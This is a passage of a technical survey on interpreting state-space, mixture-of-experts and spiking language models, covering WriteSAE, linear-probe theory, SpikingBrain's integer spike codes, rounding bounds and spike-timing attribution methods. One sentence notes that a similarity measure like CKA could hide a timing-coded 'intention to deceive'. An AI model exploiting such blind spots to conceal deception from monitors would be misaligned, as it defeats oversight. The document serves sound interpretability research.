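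Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steered models to improve their capability rather than change their behaviour. They multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5 at a layer they had identified as a bottleneck, and reported an average improvement of 8.27% across seven recurrent models and six benchmarks. In Mamba-130M, they selected 668 of 768 candidates, or 87%. Scaling the whole layer might work just as well, so the result is weak evidence that the method found the right activations.

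SAEs on the residual stream need no adaptation for hybrids. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used them to build steering vectors for a Qwen3.5 model that is both a hybrid and a mixture of experts. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B and the ordinary transformer Qwen3-8B that match in stream width, dictionary size and number of active features, so their reconstruction scores can be usefully compared. The two models also differ in training, but similar scores would suggest that recurrent layers don't make the stream harder to decompose.

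### Sparse autoencoders for the state itself

A residual-stream SAE can't show what a recurrent layer stores for later, because the layer writes a matrix and the SAE's features are vectors. Each feature in Young's WriteSAE is a column vector times a row vector, the same form as Gated DeltaNet's writes. A feature therefore needs 256 numbers, whereas an unrestricted matrix would need 16,384.

The main test replaces a single write in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the strongest active feature and compares the model's next-token predictions with those of the unmodified model. The replacement changed the predictions less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In Mamba-2, with features adapted to its writes, the result was 88.1%. However, a replacement can do better than deletion and still change the predictions substantially. In layer 17 of the Qwen model, the typical divergence from the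 original predictions was 2.58 with deletion and 1.82 with replacement.

The method failed on some other models. On Qwen3.5-4B, features beat deletion 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though its SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the smaller model's SAE. Young's conclusion lists RWKV-7 among the models where features beat deletion, but a comparison elsewhere in the paper puts the rate for that model at 45.3%. When Young retrained an SAE with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the features reappeared.

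WriteSAE can also steer a model by writing to its state. At three consecutive positions, Young wrote a direction chosen to promote a token that the small Qwen model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. The share of continuations containing the token rose from 33% to 100%. Tokens in this rank range were one of four groups tested. Across all four, the share rose from 8.3% to 25%, which implies that the other three groups had no successes before or after the edit. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

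Tools for interpreting the recurrent state are much less developed than tools for the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists three questions as open: how recurrent states store information, whether they use superposition, and how to trace causes from one state update to the next.

### Why do linear methods work at all?

Probes and steering vectors are linear, while language models are full of nonlinear functions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture forces features into a linear form. They start from four premises:

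1. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
2. Two important readers of the stream are linear: the output matrix, and the part of attention that determines what a token passes on.
3. The model uses the same parameters at every token position.
4. The logits are a linear function of the final residual stream.

They call a feature communicable if it occurs in several contexts and a linear reader can recover it. They prove that the information about such a feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. This follows because a linear reader computes w·h from a vector h, for some fixed direction w. If vectors from two contexts give the same output, they can differ only at right angles to w. With w = (1, 0), for example, the vectors (2, 5) and (2, −3) both give 2, because the second entry doesn't affect the output.

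The definition assumes that a linear reader can recover the feature, so the theorem can't show that the features people care about can be recovered this way. An experiment by Saurez and colleagues gives the argument more support. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, however, the model learned a linear code and the probe succeeded, so a nonlinear reader allows a nonlinear code but doesn't require one.

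Steering results are consistent with this. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered refusal in three transformer families while holding all attention scores fixed, and steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. The steering vectors therefore work mostly through the linear part of attention and hardly at all by changing where the model attends.

The premises hold to different degrees in the other architectures:

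| Premise | Recurrent layers | Mixture-of-experts layers | Spiking neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers add to a common stream | Yes, but content inside the state fades | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Later parts read linearly | Yes, if gates and queries are held fixed | The router does, but then makes a hard selection | The input is a weighted sum, but a threshold follows |
| Same parameters at every position | Yes | Not for the experts | Usually |
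| Linear output | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |

Recurrent models meet the premises about as well as transformers do, which is consistent with the success of probes and the tuned lens on their residual streams. Reading the state is harder because the direction that matters changes with each query. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, for example, the raw state had no clear interpretation, but projecting it onto the vocabulary revealed the stored pairs. The theory doesn't explain why function vectors do little in Mamba-2 or why WriteSAE fails on the larger Qwen model, since both models meet the premises as well as the models where the methods worked.

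In mixture-of-experts models, the router reads the residual stream linearly, so it makes sense that linear features can predict routing. The third premise is the problem, because each expert processes only the tokens it receives. A feature that only experts use could point in different directions depending on which expert receives the token, and a single probe trained on all tokens would mix those directions together. Attention and the output matrix still read every token, so training favors a consistent direction for the features they use. Researchers could check this by training a separate probe on each expert's tokens and comparing the directions.

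Spiking neurons depart furthest from the theory because they add up input over time. The leaky neuron in the first section fires after three input spikes in a row. If the three spikes arrive at steps 1, 6 and 11, its potential reaches only 0.97, below the threshold of 1, and it doesn't fire. A linear probe on input spike counts can't distinguish the two cases because the count is 3 in both, but a probe with a separate weight for each time step could.

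## SpikingBrain, a language model whose spikes encode integers

In SpikingBrain, the timing of a spike also carries information, but the designers fixed the code in advance. Each spike train represents an integer in binary, and anyone who knows the code can turn the spikes back into ordinary activations, so probes and SAEs need less adaptation than they would for leaky neurons. The process that produces these models is a bigger worry because it also replaces most of the attention layers and retrains the weights.

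Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain 1.0 in September 2025. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted the dense transformer Qwen2.5-7B into two models. The 7B model alternates between linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size recurrent state, and attention over a window of about 4,000 tokens. The 76B model is a mixture of experts. Most of its feed-forward layers run a shared expert and one of 16 routed experts, so about 12 billion parameters are active per token.

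SpikingBrain 2.0 followed in April 2026. It has 5 billion parameters and is built from Qwen3-4B. Of its 36 layers, 26 use a form of linear attention, nine attend only to selected blocks of earlier text, and the last keeps full attention.

### Why the neurons lost their dynamics

Pan and colleagues decided against leaky integrate-and-fire neurons because the leak and the reset make training more complex and less stable. These neurons also need a lot of extra machinery to reproduce the ordinary numbers inside a pre-trained model. With a fixed threshold, some neurons stay silent while others fire too much.

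They removed the leak and tied the threshold V to the average size of the activations x:

V = mean(|x|) / k

s = round(x / V)

Here s is the number the neuron sends, and k, usually 3, sets how finely it rounds. Because the neuron has no leak, its total input determines how much it fires, so the model can compute s in one step instead of simulating the neuron over time. Because the neuron also resets at every token, it is essentially a rounding function, and only the attention layers carry information from one token to the next.

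This design suits GPUs, which can work with the integers directly, without the spikes. It may suit neuromorphic chips less well. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* that an input-dependent threshold doesn't fit spike-driven hardware, because the chip has to average the activations before it can send the first spike. Their neuron keeps the rounding step fixed and learns which range of integers to use for each layer.

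### From an activation to a train of spikes

Suppose the activations have an average size of 0.6, so that V is 0.2 when k is 3. An activation of 2.63 is 13.15 steps, which rounds to 13. The simplest way to send 13 is as 13 separate spikes. SpikingBrain 1.0 also supports a version with negative spikes, and a much shorter bitwise code, which uses the binary form of the number. In binary, 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1. The receiver recovers it with a weighted sum of the spikes:

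s = Σ 2^(t−1) · s_t

where s_t is the spike at time step t. This formula sends the lowest bit first, so the spikes arrive in the order 1, 0, 1, 1:

1·1 + 0·2 + 1·4 + 1·8 = 13

Multiplying by V gives 2.6, which is 0.03 below the original activation.

The sparsity figures for SpikingBrain 1.0 come from a signed version of this code. SpikingBrain 2.0 also uses a signed version, with seven steps, in which 13 becomes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and −13 has −1 in place of each 1. At each step, the chip only has to add or subtract the weights of the inputs that spiked. It then doubles each step's result once for each earlier step and adds up the results. For an input of 13, this gives exactly the same answer as multiplying the weights by 13.

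Counting spikes, a common way to measure a neuron's activity, would mislead here. The number 7 takes three spikes and the number 8 takes one, so the stronger activation looks weaker. A probe should read the decoded integer, or equivalently give the spike at step t a weight proportional to 2^(t−1). Letting the probe learn a separate weight for each step is riskier because it gives the probe more capacity to learn the task by itself. For example, such a probe could detect whether an integer is odd, which a linear probe on the activation can't do.

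### How far rounding can move a probe

Rounding changes each activation by at most half a step. If nothing exceeds the largest integer the code can express, the score of a linear probe with weights w therefore changes by at most

(V / 2) · Σ |wᵢ|

For example, suppose a probe has weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and the activations are 2.63, 0.47 and −1.12. If V is 0.2, the integers are 13, 2 and −6, which decode to 2.6, 0.4 and −1.2. Without the constant b, the probe's score is 0.565 on the original activations and 0.6 on the decoded ones. The difference of 0.035 is within the bound of 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.175.

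For large probes the bound is very pessimistic, because it covers the case where every rounding error shifts the score in the same direction. A probe that reads 2,500 activations with weights of 0.02 or −0.02 has a bound of 5. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, they mostly cancel, and the typical error in the score is about 0.06.

An SAE's encoder also starts by computing weighted sums, so the same bound applies to each sum. In a *Qwen-Scope* SAE that keeps the 50 strongest features, a small error could replace the 50th with the 51st, but that should do little harm because the two would have nearly the same strength.

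The probe needs the threshold V as well as the integer, because 13 represents 2.6 when V is 0.2 but 1.3 when V is 0.1. In SpikingBrain 2.0, each group of 128 activations has its own step size, so the researcher needs every group's step size.

Very large activations are a more serious problem. Seven signed bits can express integers up to 127, so with V at 0.2 the code can't represent anything much above 25. A group that contains an activation of 254 needs a step of at least 2 to avoid clipping it, and any activation in the group smaller than 1 then becomes zero. The bound still holds but is ten times larger. This could easily happen at the tokens with massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied. Clipping would matter even more in the default version of Zhou and colleagues' neuron, whose four time steps allow only five values. The step size may also depend on the kind of input. *SpikeMLLM*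 (2026), which both SpikingBrain papers cite for the bitwise code, gives text more time steps than it gives images, so a probe could be more accurate on one than on the other.

The bound covers rounding at only one place. By layer 20, the model has rounded its activations many times, and it uses weights rounded to 8 bits. These errors may stay small, but in the 76B model even a tiny error can change which routed expert runs. SpikingBrain 2.0 has no experts, but a tiny error could change which blocks of text it attends to or which parts of its recurrent state it updates.

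A researcher who runs SpikingBrain on a GPU may not need to decode any spikes. The model rounds the inputs to its weight matrices, so the residual stream is still available as ordinary numbers. Rounding affects a probe there only through errors from earlier layers.

Steering should also still work after rounding. Suppose a steering vector adds 0.05 to every activation while V stays at 0.2. An activation of 2.6 becomes 2.65, which still rounds to 13. But 2.67 becomes 2.72, which rounds to 14 instead of 13. Over many activations, about a quarter rise by a whole step of 0.2, so the average increase is still 0.05.

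Like a firing threshold, rounding gives no useful gradient, so Pan and colleagues ignore the rounding when they compute gradients during training. Attribution methods could do the same. The error in each activation's value would be at most half a rounding step, which is much less harmful than missing a switch between experts.

### What the sparsity and energy figures measure

Pan and colleagues report a spike-sequence sparsity of 64.31% for SpikingBrain 2.0, which means that about 36% of the positions in the spike trains contain a spike. That is an average of 2.5 spikes per activation over seven steps. This sparsity does not show that most neurons are off, because an active neuron can leave most of its positions empty. A neuron encoding the integer 8, for example, spikes at only one of seven positions. In SpikingBrain 1.0, only 18.4% of channels sent no spikes at all.

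This kind of sparsity gives no reason to expect more monosemantic neurons, because the zeros in a binary number depend only on the encoding. The sparsity figure also changes with the number of steps. The 69.15% reported for SpikingBrain 1.0 assumes three steps, enough for integers up to 7, so it isn't comparable with the figure for 2.0.

The efficiency results come from very different kinds of evidence:

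| Model | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.7% less energy per operation than 16-bit floating point, and 85.2% less than 8-bit integers | Calculation from published energy costs |
| 2.0 | 70.6% less chip area than an 8-bit integer design | Circuit synthesized in software |
| 2.0 | 48.1% less power at 250 MHz and 46.5% less at 500 MHz | Gate-level simulation with real network inputs |
| 2.0 | First token arrives 10 times sooner than with Qwen3-4B on a 4-million-token input | Measurement on GPUs |

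The calculation for 1.0 multiplies an average of 1.13 spikes by 0.03 picojoules per addition and compares the result with 1.5 picojoules for a floating-point operation. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes ideal hardware. For example, it leaves out the energy that control circuits use.

The simulation for 2.0 is more realistic, but it compares power and area, not the time each multiplication takes. The spiking design feeds in the bits one after another. If this makes each multiplication take more than twice as long, it would use more energy despite drawing about half the power. The GPU speed-up was measured, but it comes from the new attention layers, not the spikes.

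In *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran a related 1.5-billion-parameter spiking model on a programmable chip. It produced 161.8 tokens per second using 13.8 watts of dynamic power. They report 19.8 times the energy efficiency of a conventional model on an A800 GPU.

### The conversion changes more than the spikes do

Pan and colleagues report a 0.69% performance drop for the spiking version of SpikingBrain 2.0 relative to the full-precision version. Over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9%, full-precision SpikingBrain 2.0 averaged 63.9%, and the spiking version averaged 63.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from converting Qwen3-4B to SpikingBrain 2.0, before spikes were added. Some benchmarks had larger losses than the average. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the score fell from 85.0% to 76.3% after the conversion and to 74.9% with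 spikes.

An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B separates the two changes more directly. Pan and colleagues built versions with and without each component, using 5 billion tokens of training:

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Spike coding only | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| New attention only | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| New attention and spike coding | 54.9% | 57.4% |

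The new attention lowered the MMLU score by 5.7 points, and spike coding alone lowered it by 0.6. Benchmark scores don't show whether the model's internal features changed, so a probe trained on the earlier model could fail even where the model lost no ability.

There are reasons to expect some features to stay where they were. SpikingBrain 2.0 inherits most of its parameters from Qwen3-4B, including the feed-forward weights. Just after the attention layers change, the model is barely better than guessing, with a loss above 10. Its first stage of training, on 3 billion tokens, then uses Qwen3-4B as a teacher. SpikingBrain learns to match the teacher's predictions and also, at each layer l, its attention outputs:

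L(l) = average over tokens of ‖h_student − h_teacher‖²

Attention writes these outputs into the residual stream, so this loss encourages the new layers to keep using the old directions. But the model then trains on 11 billion more tokens, followed by a million instruction and reasoning examples, and its features may drift during these stages.

The whole conversion took about 4,656 hours of A100 GPU time, or about six days on 32 GPUs. SpikingBrain 1.0 was converted using about 150 billion tokens and no teacher model, so there is less reason to expect Qwen2.5's directions to carry over to it. The vision-language version of 2.0 may be the best candidate for reusing old probes, because its training matches the final output of each layer rather than just the attention output.

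Other methods for converting language models into spiking ones try to change the model less. Chen, Song and Sun present one in *LAS* that they call loss-less. If it preserves the internal activations as well as the answers, probes trained on the original model should work unchanged on the decoded spikes.

### Testing old probes on a converted model

No published study appears to have applied probes or SAEs to SpikingBrain or any other spiking language model. In the closest work, Xu and colleagues treated their spiking model as a population of neurons and measured its activity with tools from neuroscience, including Shannon entropy (how varied the activity is) and mutual information (how much the activity reveals about something else). They found that the model encoded information more effectively when processing unambiguous sentences than ambiguous ones.

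Such measures can show that spikes contain information, but not which direction represents a concept or whether the model uses it. The results may also partly reflect the code that turns integers into spikes. Xu and colleagues' model, like SpikingBrain, computes integers first and then expands them into spikes, so the expansion rule determines the pattern within each spike train. Repeating the analysis with a different code for the same integers would show how much the code affects the results.

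The versions of Qwen3-1.7B in the table above would be well suited to testing probes, because *Qwen-Scope* already provides SAEs for every layer of that model. As a control, researchers would also need to train the original Qwen3-1.7B on the same 5 billion tokens without changing its attention. They could train probes for properties such as truthfulness or refusal on the original model and apply them unchanged at the same layer of each version. They could then retrain the probes on each version and compare the scores.

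If an old probe still works, the model still encodes the property in the same direction. If only the retrained probe works, the model encodes the property in a different direction. If neither works, a linear probe can no longer read the property at that layer. If the control showed a similar loss, the cause would be further training rather than the new attention. Researchers could also run the original SAEs on each version and compare the reconstruction errors.

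The rounding bound suggests that spike coding alone will make little difference. The effect of the new attention is much harder to predict and may depend on prompt length. In a test that hides one fact in a long text, a version of Qwen3-1.7B with the new attention found the fact 97% of the time at 4,000 tokens but 44% of the time at 8,000, where the original model found it 98% of the time. A probe for something mentioned early in a long prompt could therefore fail because the information never reached the token the probe reads, even if the feature's direction hadn't changed. Running the probes on both short and long prompts would distinguish missing information from a changed direction.

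## Spiking networks in which timing carries information

A network of leaky neurons, unlike SpikingBrain, can learn its own code in which the timing of spikes matters. Researchers have to discover that code before their other methods will work.

Take two neurons, A and B, that each fire once on every input. If A fires first, the input belongs to class 1, and if B fires first, it belongs to class 0. The spike counts are 1 and 1 in both cases. A probe on counts therefore gives every input the same score, and no amount of training data will lift it above guessing. A probe that receives the spike times only has to compute

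score = t_B − t_A

which is positive when A came first. This is still a linear probe, but it reads a different quantity.

A single leaky neuron can also respond to the order in which its inputs fire. Suppose its potential halves at every step, its threshold is 1, and inputs A and B have weights of 0.5 and 0.8. If A fires at step 1 and B at step 2, the potential reaches 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05 and the neuron fires. In the reverse order, the potential reaches only 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the neuron doesn't fire. Without the leak, the potential would reach 1.3 in either order, and the neuron would fire at step 2.

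### Time bins and jitter

Researchers often cut a recording into fixed time bins and count the spikes in each. Suppose the bins are 5 ms wide, neuron A fires at 4 ms and neuron B fires at 6 ms. The spikes fall into different bins, so the counts show which neuron fired first. If the whole pattern arrives 2 ms later, both spikes fall into the second bin and the counts no longer show the order. With a 2 ms gap and a random starting time, this happens on 60% of inputs. A probe that reads the counts has to guess on those inputs and can get the other 40% right, so its accuracy is at best 70%.

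Narrower bins cause the opposite problem by making a probe too sensitive to absolute spike times. With 1 ms bins, a probe trained only on spikes at 4 and 6 ms learns weights for those two moments. If the pattern shifts by 1 ms, both spikes fall into bins that were empty during training, so the probe has learned no weights for them. Training on shifted copies of the pattern or giving the probe the difference between the spike times would fix this.

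Neither remedy helps if each spike moves independently. If each spike's time varies with a standard deviation of 1 ms, two spikes 2 ms apart swap order on about 8% of inputs, and with a standard deviation of 2 ms they swap on about 24%. Jitter in the recording equipment causes errors only in the probe's output, but jitter inside the network also changes what later neurons receive, so a probe that reports the reversed order is then correct.

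### Do trained networks use timing?

Spiking networks may not use timing even when they could. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared spiking image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same shape. Both were ResNets, in which each block adds its output to a running stream, much as a transformer layer does. The spiking versions used leaky neurons, usually ran for four time steps, and were trained with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the threshold's unusable slope with the slope of a smoother function.

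Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it starts with a table of how similar the network's responses are for every pair of images. It then compares the two tables, K and L, after centring them:

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

The term tr(KL) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of tables K and L. A score of 1 means that images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other, even if none of their neurons correspond. A high score therefore doesn't imply that a probe's direction would transfer.

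In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, most layers had similarity scores above 0.5, and some scored nearly 1. Making the networks eight times wider raised most layers above 0.8. In very deep networks the two kinds diverged, but the similarity recovered to nearly 1 wherever a block's output rejoined the residual stream. Increasing the time steps from 4 to 128 made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the time dimension adds little to what these networks represent.

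They also tested how much the network needs its time steps by cutting them to one in some layers. Accuracy was 89.7% with all four steps, 88.8% with one step in the early layers, and 87.4% with one step in the late layers. Late layers therefore benefit from several steps, but perhaps not from timing, because the cut also makes spike counts coarser. A neuron can send any count from 0 to 4 over four steps, but only 0 or 1 over one step. Shuffling the spikes within each neuron's train would be a cleaner test because it destroys timing but preserves the counts.

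Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality*, used the same measure and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that "SNNs and ANNs learn very different representations". The two experiments differ in nearly everything else:

| | Li and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks compared | Spiking and ordinary ResNets of 20 to 164 layers | Spiking networks with hidden layers of 120 and 84 neurons |
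| Input | The same photograph at every time step | Handwritten digits recorded as changes in brightness over time |
| Training | Surrogate gradients for the spiking networks | One network converted from an ordinary one, the others trained directly |
| Similarity | Above 0.5 in most layers of the 20-layer network | Low in every layer between the converted network and the others |

In their comparison, Lin and colleagues use a spiking network converted from an ordinary network in place of the ordinary network itself. That is reasonable if conversion preserves the original features, but conversion can also affect the similarity score, CKA, which here treats every time step as a separate entry. If two similar images produce the spike trains 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the same neuron, their spike counts are equal but their similarity is zero. A converted network in which only the counts matter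 could easily produce such trains, and its CKA with other networks would fall even if the counts matched perfectly.

Spiking networks with the same architecture can also learn quite different representations if they are trained with different rules. Lin and colleagues trained one small architecture with backpropagation through time, which sends errors back through every layer and time step, and with two rules that are more local, e-prop and DECOLLE. Backpropagation and e-prop produced similar representations in the first two layers, but DECOLLE, in which each layer learns from its own error signal, produced representations dissimilar to backpropagation's.

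The type of input probably explains much of the disagreement too. A photograph repeated at every step contains no timing information for the network to use. When Li and colleagues switched to event recordings of the CIFAR-10 images, similarity fell from 0.9 in the early layers to 0.5 in the late ones. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the ordinary network received all the events summed into one frame, while the spiking network received ten frames.

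A high CKA can also hide a timing code. Suppose the ordinary network represents one property, and the spiking network represents the same property plus an independent one, half as strong, that only timing carries. The score is

1 / √(1 + 0.5⁴) = 0.97

and the two networks look nearly identical. If the hidden property were an intention to deceive, the missing 0.03 would be the part that mattered. CKA is a reasonable way to compare what dominates two layers, but a probe for a particular property, run on the intact spikes and on shuffled ones, would say much more about timing.

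The sceptical conclusion is probably right for most current networks. The review *Precise spiking motifs in neurobiological and neuromorphic data* (2024) describes spiking networks that use precise spike times as "notable exceptions". But findings about current rate-like networks may be a poor guide to networks designed around timing.

### How much could spike order store?

Eugene Izhikevich is the best-known advocate of such a design, and his model of precisely timed firing patterns is one of the review's exceptions. *Spiking Manifesto* (Izhikevich, 2025) considers 60 neurons that each fire once. Counting spikes gives only one possible pattern, sixty ones, but the spikes can arrive in 60! different orders (about 8 × 10⁸¹), more than the number of particles in the visible universe.

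Exact times allow more patterns still, up to the precision with which a receiver can tell them apart. If n neurons each fire once in one of m distinguishable time bins, there are

mⁿ

patterns. For 100 neurons and 100 bins of 1 ms, that is 100¹⁰⁰.

This is a decisive argument against interpreting such a network through its spike counts, but a weaker argument that spikes hold more information than ordinary activations. A dense layer of 100 neurons, each with 100 distinguishable levels, also has 100¹⁰⁰ states. Izhikevich gets a much smaller number for ordinary networks by counting only nearly perpendicular directions, which dot products can separate reliably. He accepts that a list of spike times is a vector like any other, but claims that networks should use it differently, by comparing its entries with one another.

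His own model does this with look-up tables. Each table watches a few pairs of neurons and records which of each pair fired later. Suppose a table checks whether neuron 1 fired after neuron 2, neuron 2 after neuron 3, and neuron 3 after neuron 5. The answers no, yes, yes give the binary number 011, or 3, so the table outputs the vector stored in row 3. The layer adds up one row from each table:

y = Σᵢ Sᵢ,ⱼ₍ᵢ₎

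where j(i) is the row that table i selected. The sum gives the spike times for the next layer. Nothing in the calculation simulates a membrane potential or steps through time within a pattern.

A 5-million-parameter recurrent version predicted the next character of English text about as well as recurrent networks from 2016 with two or three times as many parameters. A transformer version with 806 million parameters did considerably better. Izhikevich ran the spiking simulations on a laptop and says the approach could improve performance a thousandfold. He is the founder and chief executive of SpikeCore, according to the listing for Stanford University's *MBCT Seminar*, which gives him a commercial stake in the idea.

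Such a network would be easy to interpret in some respects. The recurrent version's main layer has 64 tables, each with ten comparisons and therefore 1,024 rows. Someone who records the 64 row numbers can attribute every entry of the output to the exact stored vectors that produced it. But as with a fixed MoE route, this doesn't explain why the tables selected those rows.

Linear methods would work less well. The row for 011 can hold a vector unrelated to those in neighbouring rows, so the network may respond to a combination of spike orders that no single direction in the vector of spike times captures. Steering would have abrupt effects. Delaying every neuron equally changes none of the comparisons. Delaying just one changes nothing until its spike moves past another neuron's, and then a table may switch to a different row.

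Jitter is a more serious problem here. If two neurons fire almost together, a little noise can reverse their order and select a different row, although a biological network might treat the two patterns as the same. Izhikevich acknowledges the problem and describes an alternative that sorts spikes into time bins. Small reversals within a bin then have no effect, but noise can still push a spike near the edge of a bin into a neighboring one.

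### Heatmaps from spike intervals

The methods that researchers have built specifically for spiking networks mostly explain one decision at a time. Spike Activation Map (SAM), which Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, introduced, shows where in an image a network is most active. It rests on an observation from neuroscience, that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. Each earlier spike, at time t′, contributes

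exp(−γ|t − t′|)

to its neuron's score at time t, where γ sets how fast the contribution fades. Adding the scores over all the channels at each position gives a heatmap.

If a spike's contribution halves at every step, then at step 10 a neuron that fired at steps 8 and 9 scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. One that fired at steps 2 and 5 scores about 0.035. Both fired twice, so SAM does use timing, although it would reduce to a spike count if the decay rate γ were zero.

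Kim and Panda applied SAM to VGG11, an 11-layer image network, on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of a standard photograph collection. They had first adapted a popular gradient-based heatmap, but errors from approximate gradients built up through the layers and blurred the result. SAM needs no gradients. It also uses no class label, so if a photograph contains a dog and a ball, the map may highlight both without indicating which led to the answer "dog".

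SAM also ignores the weights, so it measures activity rather than influence. In the two-neuron example, it gives the higher score to whichever neuron fired last. The image network's input was rate-coded, with each pixel's brightness setting the probability of a spike at each step, so the exact input times were random. Short intervals between spikes in such a network may indicate little more than a high firing rate.

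### Adding the weights

Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA) fills part of this gap. Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, combined spike times with the network's weights and its output probabilities. For each layer they form a matrix N of fading spike scores, with the same rate of decay as the neurons' own potentials, and multiply it by the weights W. The attribution at one time step is the product over the layers:

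N₁W₁ · N₂W₂ · … · P

where P contains the probability that the network gives each class. One version also gives a small negative score to a neuron that stays silent, on the grounds that silence lets the next neuron's potential decay. Including silence improved the explanations.

For the order-detecting neuron at the start of this section, the spike scores and weights reproduce the calculation exactly. When A fires first, A contributes 0.25 and B contributes 0.8. When B fires first, B contributes 0.4 and A contributes 0.5. The attributions distinguish the two orders, but they understate A's role in the first case. Without A's 0.25, the potential would reach only 0.8 and the neuron wouldn't fire, so A is as necessary as B. A sum of contributions can't show this because it leaves out the threshold.

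Nguyen and colleagues tested small fully connected networks on two time-series datasets. One recorded household activities with binary sensors in two homes, and the other was synthetic, with one class for each of the four combinations of two on–off sensors. They report that TSA picks out a small set of relevant inputs and gives similar explanations for similar inputs. The synthetic test is valuable because the right answer is known. But the label at each moment depends only on the two sensors' states at that moment, so the test can't show whether TSA would explain a decision that depended on which sensor came on first.

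At the time, they knew of only two earlier major works on explaining spiking networks, SAM and a method by Jeyasothy and colleagues. The second describes how input values relate to outcomes across a whole model, but it works only for a particular design with no hidden layers.

### Proofs about very small networks

Heatmaps and attributions can be wrong. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) avoid this by proving their explanations. They restrict every weight to 0 or 1, or to −1, 0 or 1 in larger networks. They then write the network as a set of logical equations, in which the variable for each neuron at each time step is true if the neuron fires and false otherwise.

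An explanation is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the output, where removing any pixel would lose the guarantee. For example, if a neuron needs two spikes to fire and receives one each from inputs 1, 2 and 3, then inputs 1 and 2 are an explanation because they are enough together but not alone. Inputs 2 and 3 are also an explanation, so a proven explanation may not be the only one.

The search starts with all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and tries to drop them one at a time. After each removal, an automated solver checks whether the output still follows. Kar and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer. Their first solver handled pure logic and took hours per explanation. The second could also do integer arithmetic:

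| Digits | Hidden neurons | Time, logic only | Time, with arithmetic | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 3 minutes | 98 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 8 minutes | 214 |
| 3 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 8 minutes | 164 |
| 10 | 32 | not reported | 60 minutes | 280 |
| 10 | 64 | not reported | 47 minutes | 432 |
| 10 | 128 | not reported | 16 minutes | 437 |

The guarantee is useful because a proven explanation can't include a pixel that has no connection to the hidden layer. SHAP, a widely used method that scores inputs by sampling, marked such pixels as relevant. They made up 37% of its selections with a million samples and 57% with ten thousand.

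A list of 437 pixels, more than half the image, is still hard to call an explanation in the everyday sense, because it shows which pixels were sufficient for the output without describing any concept. Kar and colleagues also left out the two things that matter most for timing. They used neurons without a leak, which are easier to turn into logic, and avoided temporal codes because the extra time steps would make the search much harder. Each explanation relates the output at one time step only to the pixels at that step, so it can't include the order in which neurons fired.

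In principle, the equations could capture spike timing because they already have a separate variable for each neuron at each step. Kar and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other spike codes. A solver might then prove that neuron A spiking at step 1 and neuron B spiking at step 2 was sufficient for the output. The obstacle is size, since the largest network here has only 128 hidden neurons.

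### Groups that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) comes closest to circuit analysis. It studies a spiking ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters and 72% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. For each target neuron, the researchers looked for neurons in the previous layer whose spikes coincided with its own more often than chance. They estimated chance by shifting the spike trains against each other 150 times. The neurons that passed this test form the target neuron's group.

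They then plotted how often the target fires against the number of group members firing at the same step. The target mostly stays silent until an unusually large part of the group fires together, after which its firing probability climbs steeply. On average, the climb began when about 16% of the group fired together, a level that only 8% of events exceeded. These averages cover only neurons whose curves fit this shape well. Knowing which members fired did not significantly improve predictions over knowing only how many did.

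Some of this follows from how the researchers built the groups. They chose neurons that fire when the target does, so the target is bound to fire more when many of them fire. Two neurons that both respond to dogs will correlate even when neither drives the other, and the groups include neurons with no direct connection to the target. But when the weights were scrambled, the characteristic response curves disappeared in the early and middle layers, even though about as many pairs still correlated. This is evidence against a purely statistical explanation.

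The researchers leave causal tests for later work. One such test would silence a group of neurons and compare the effect with that of silencing equally active neurons outside the group. This would show whether the group does what the curves suggest.

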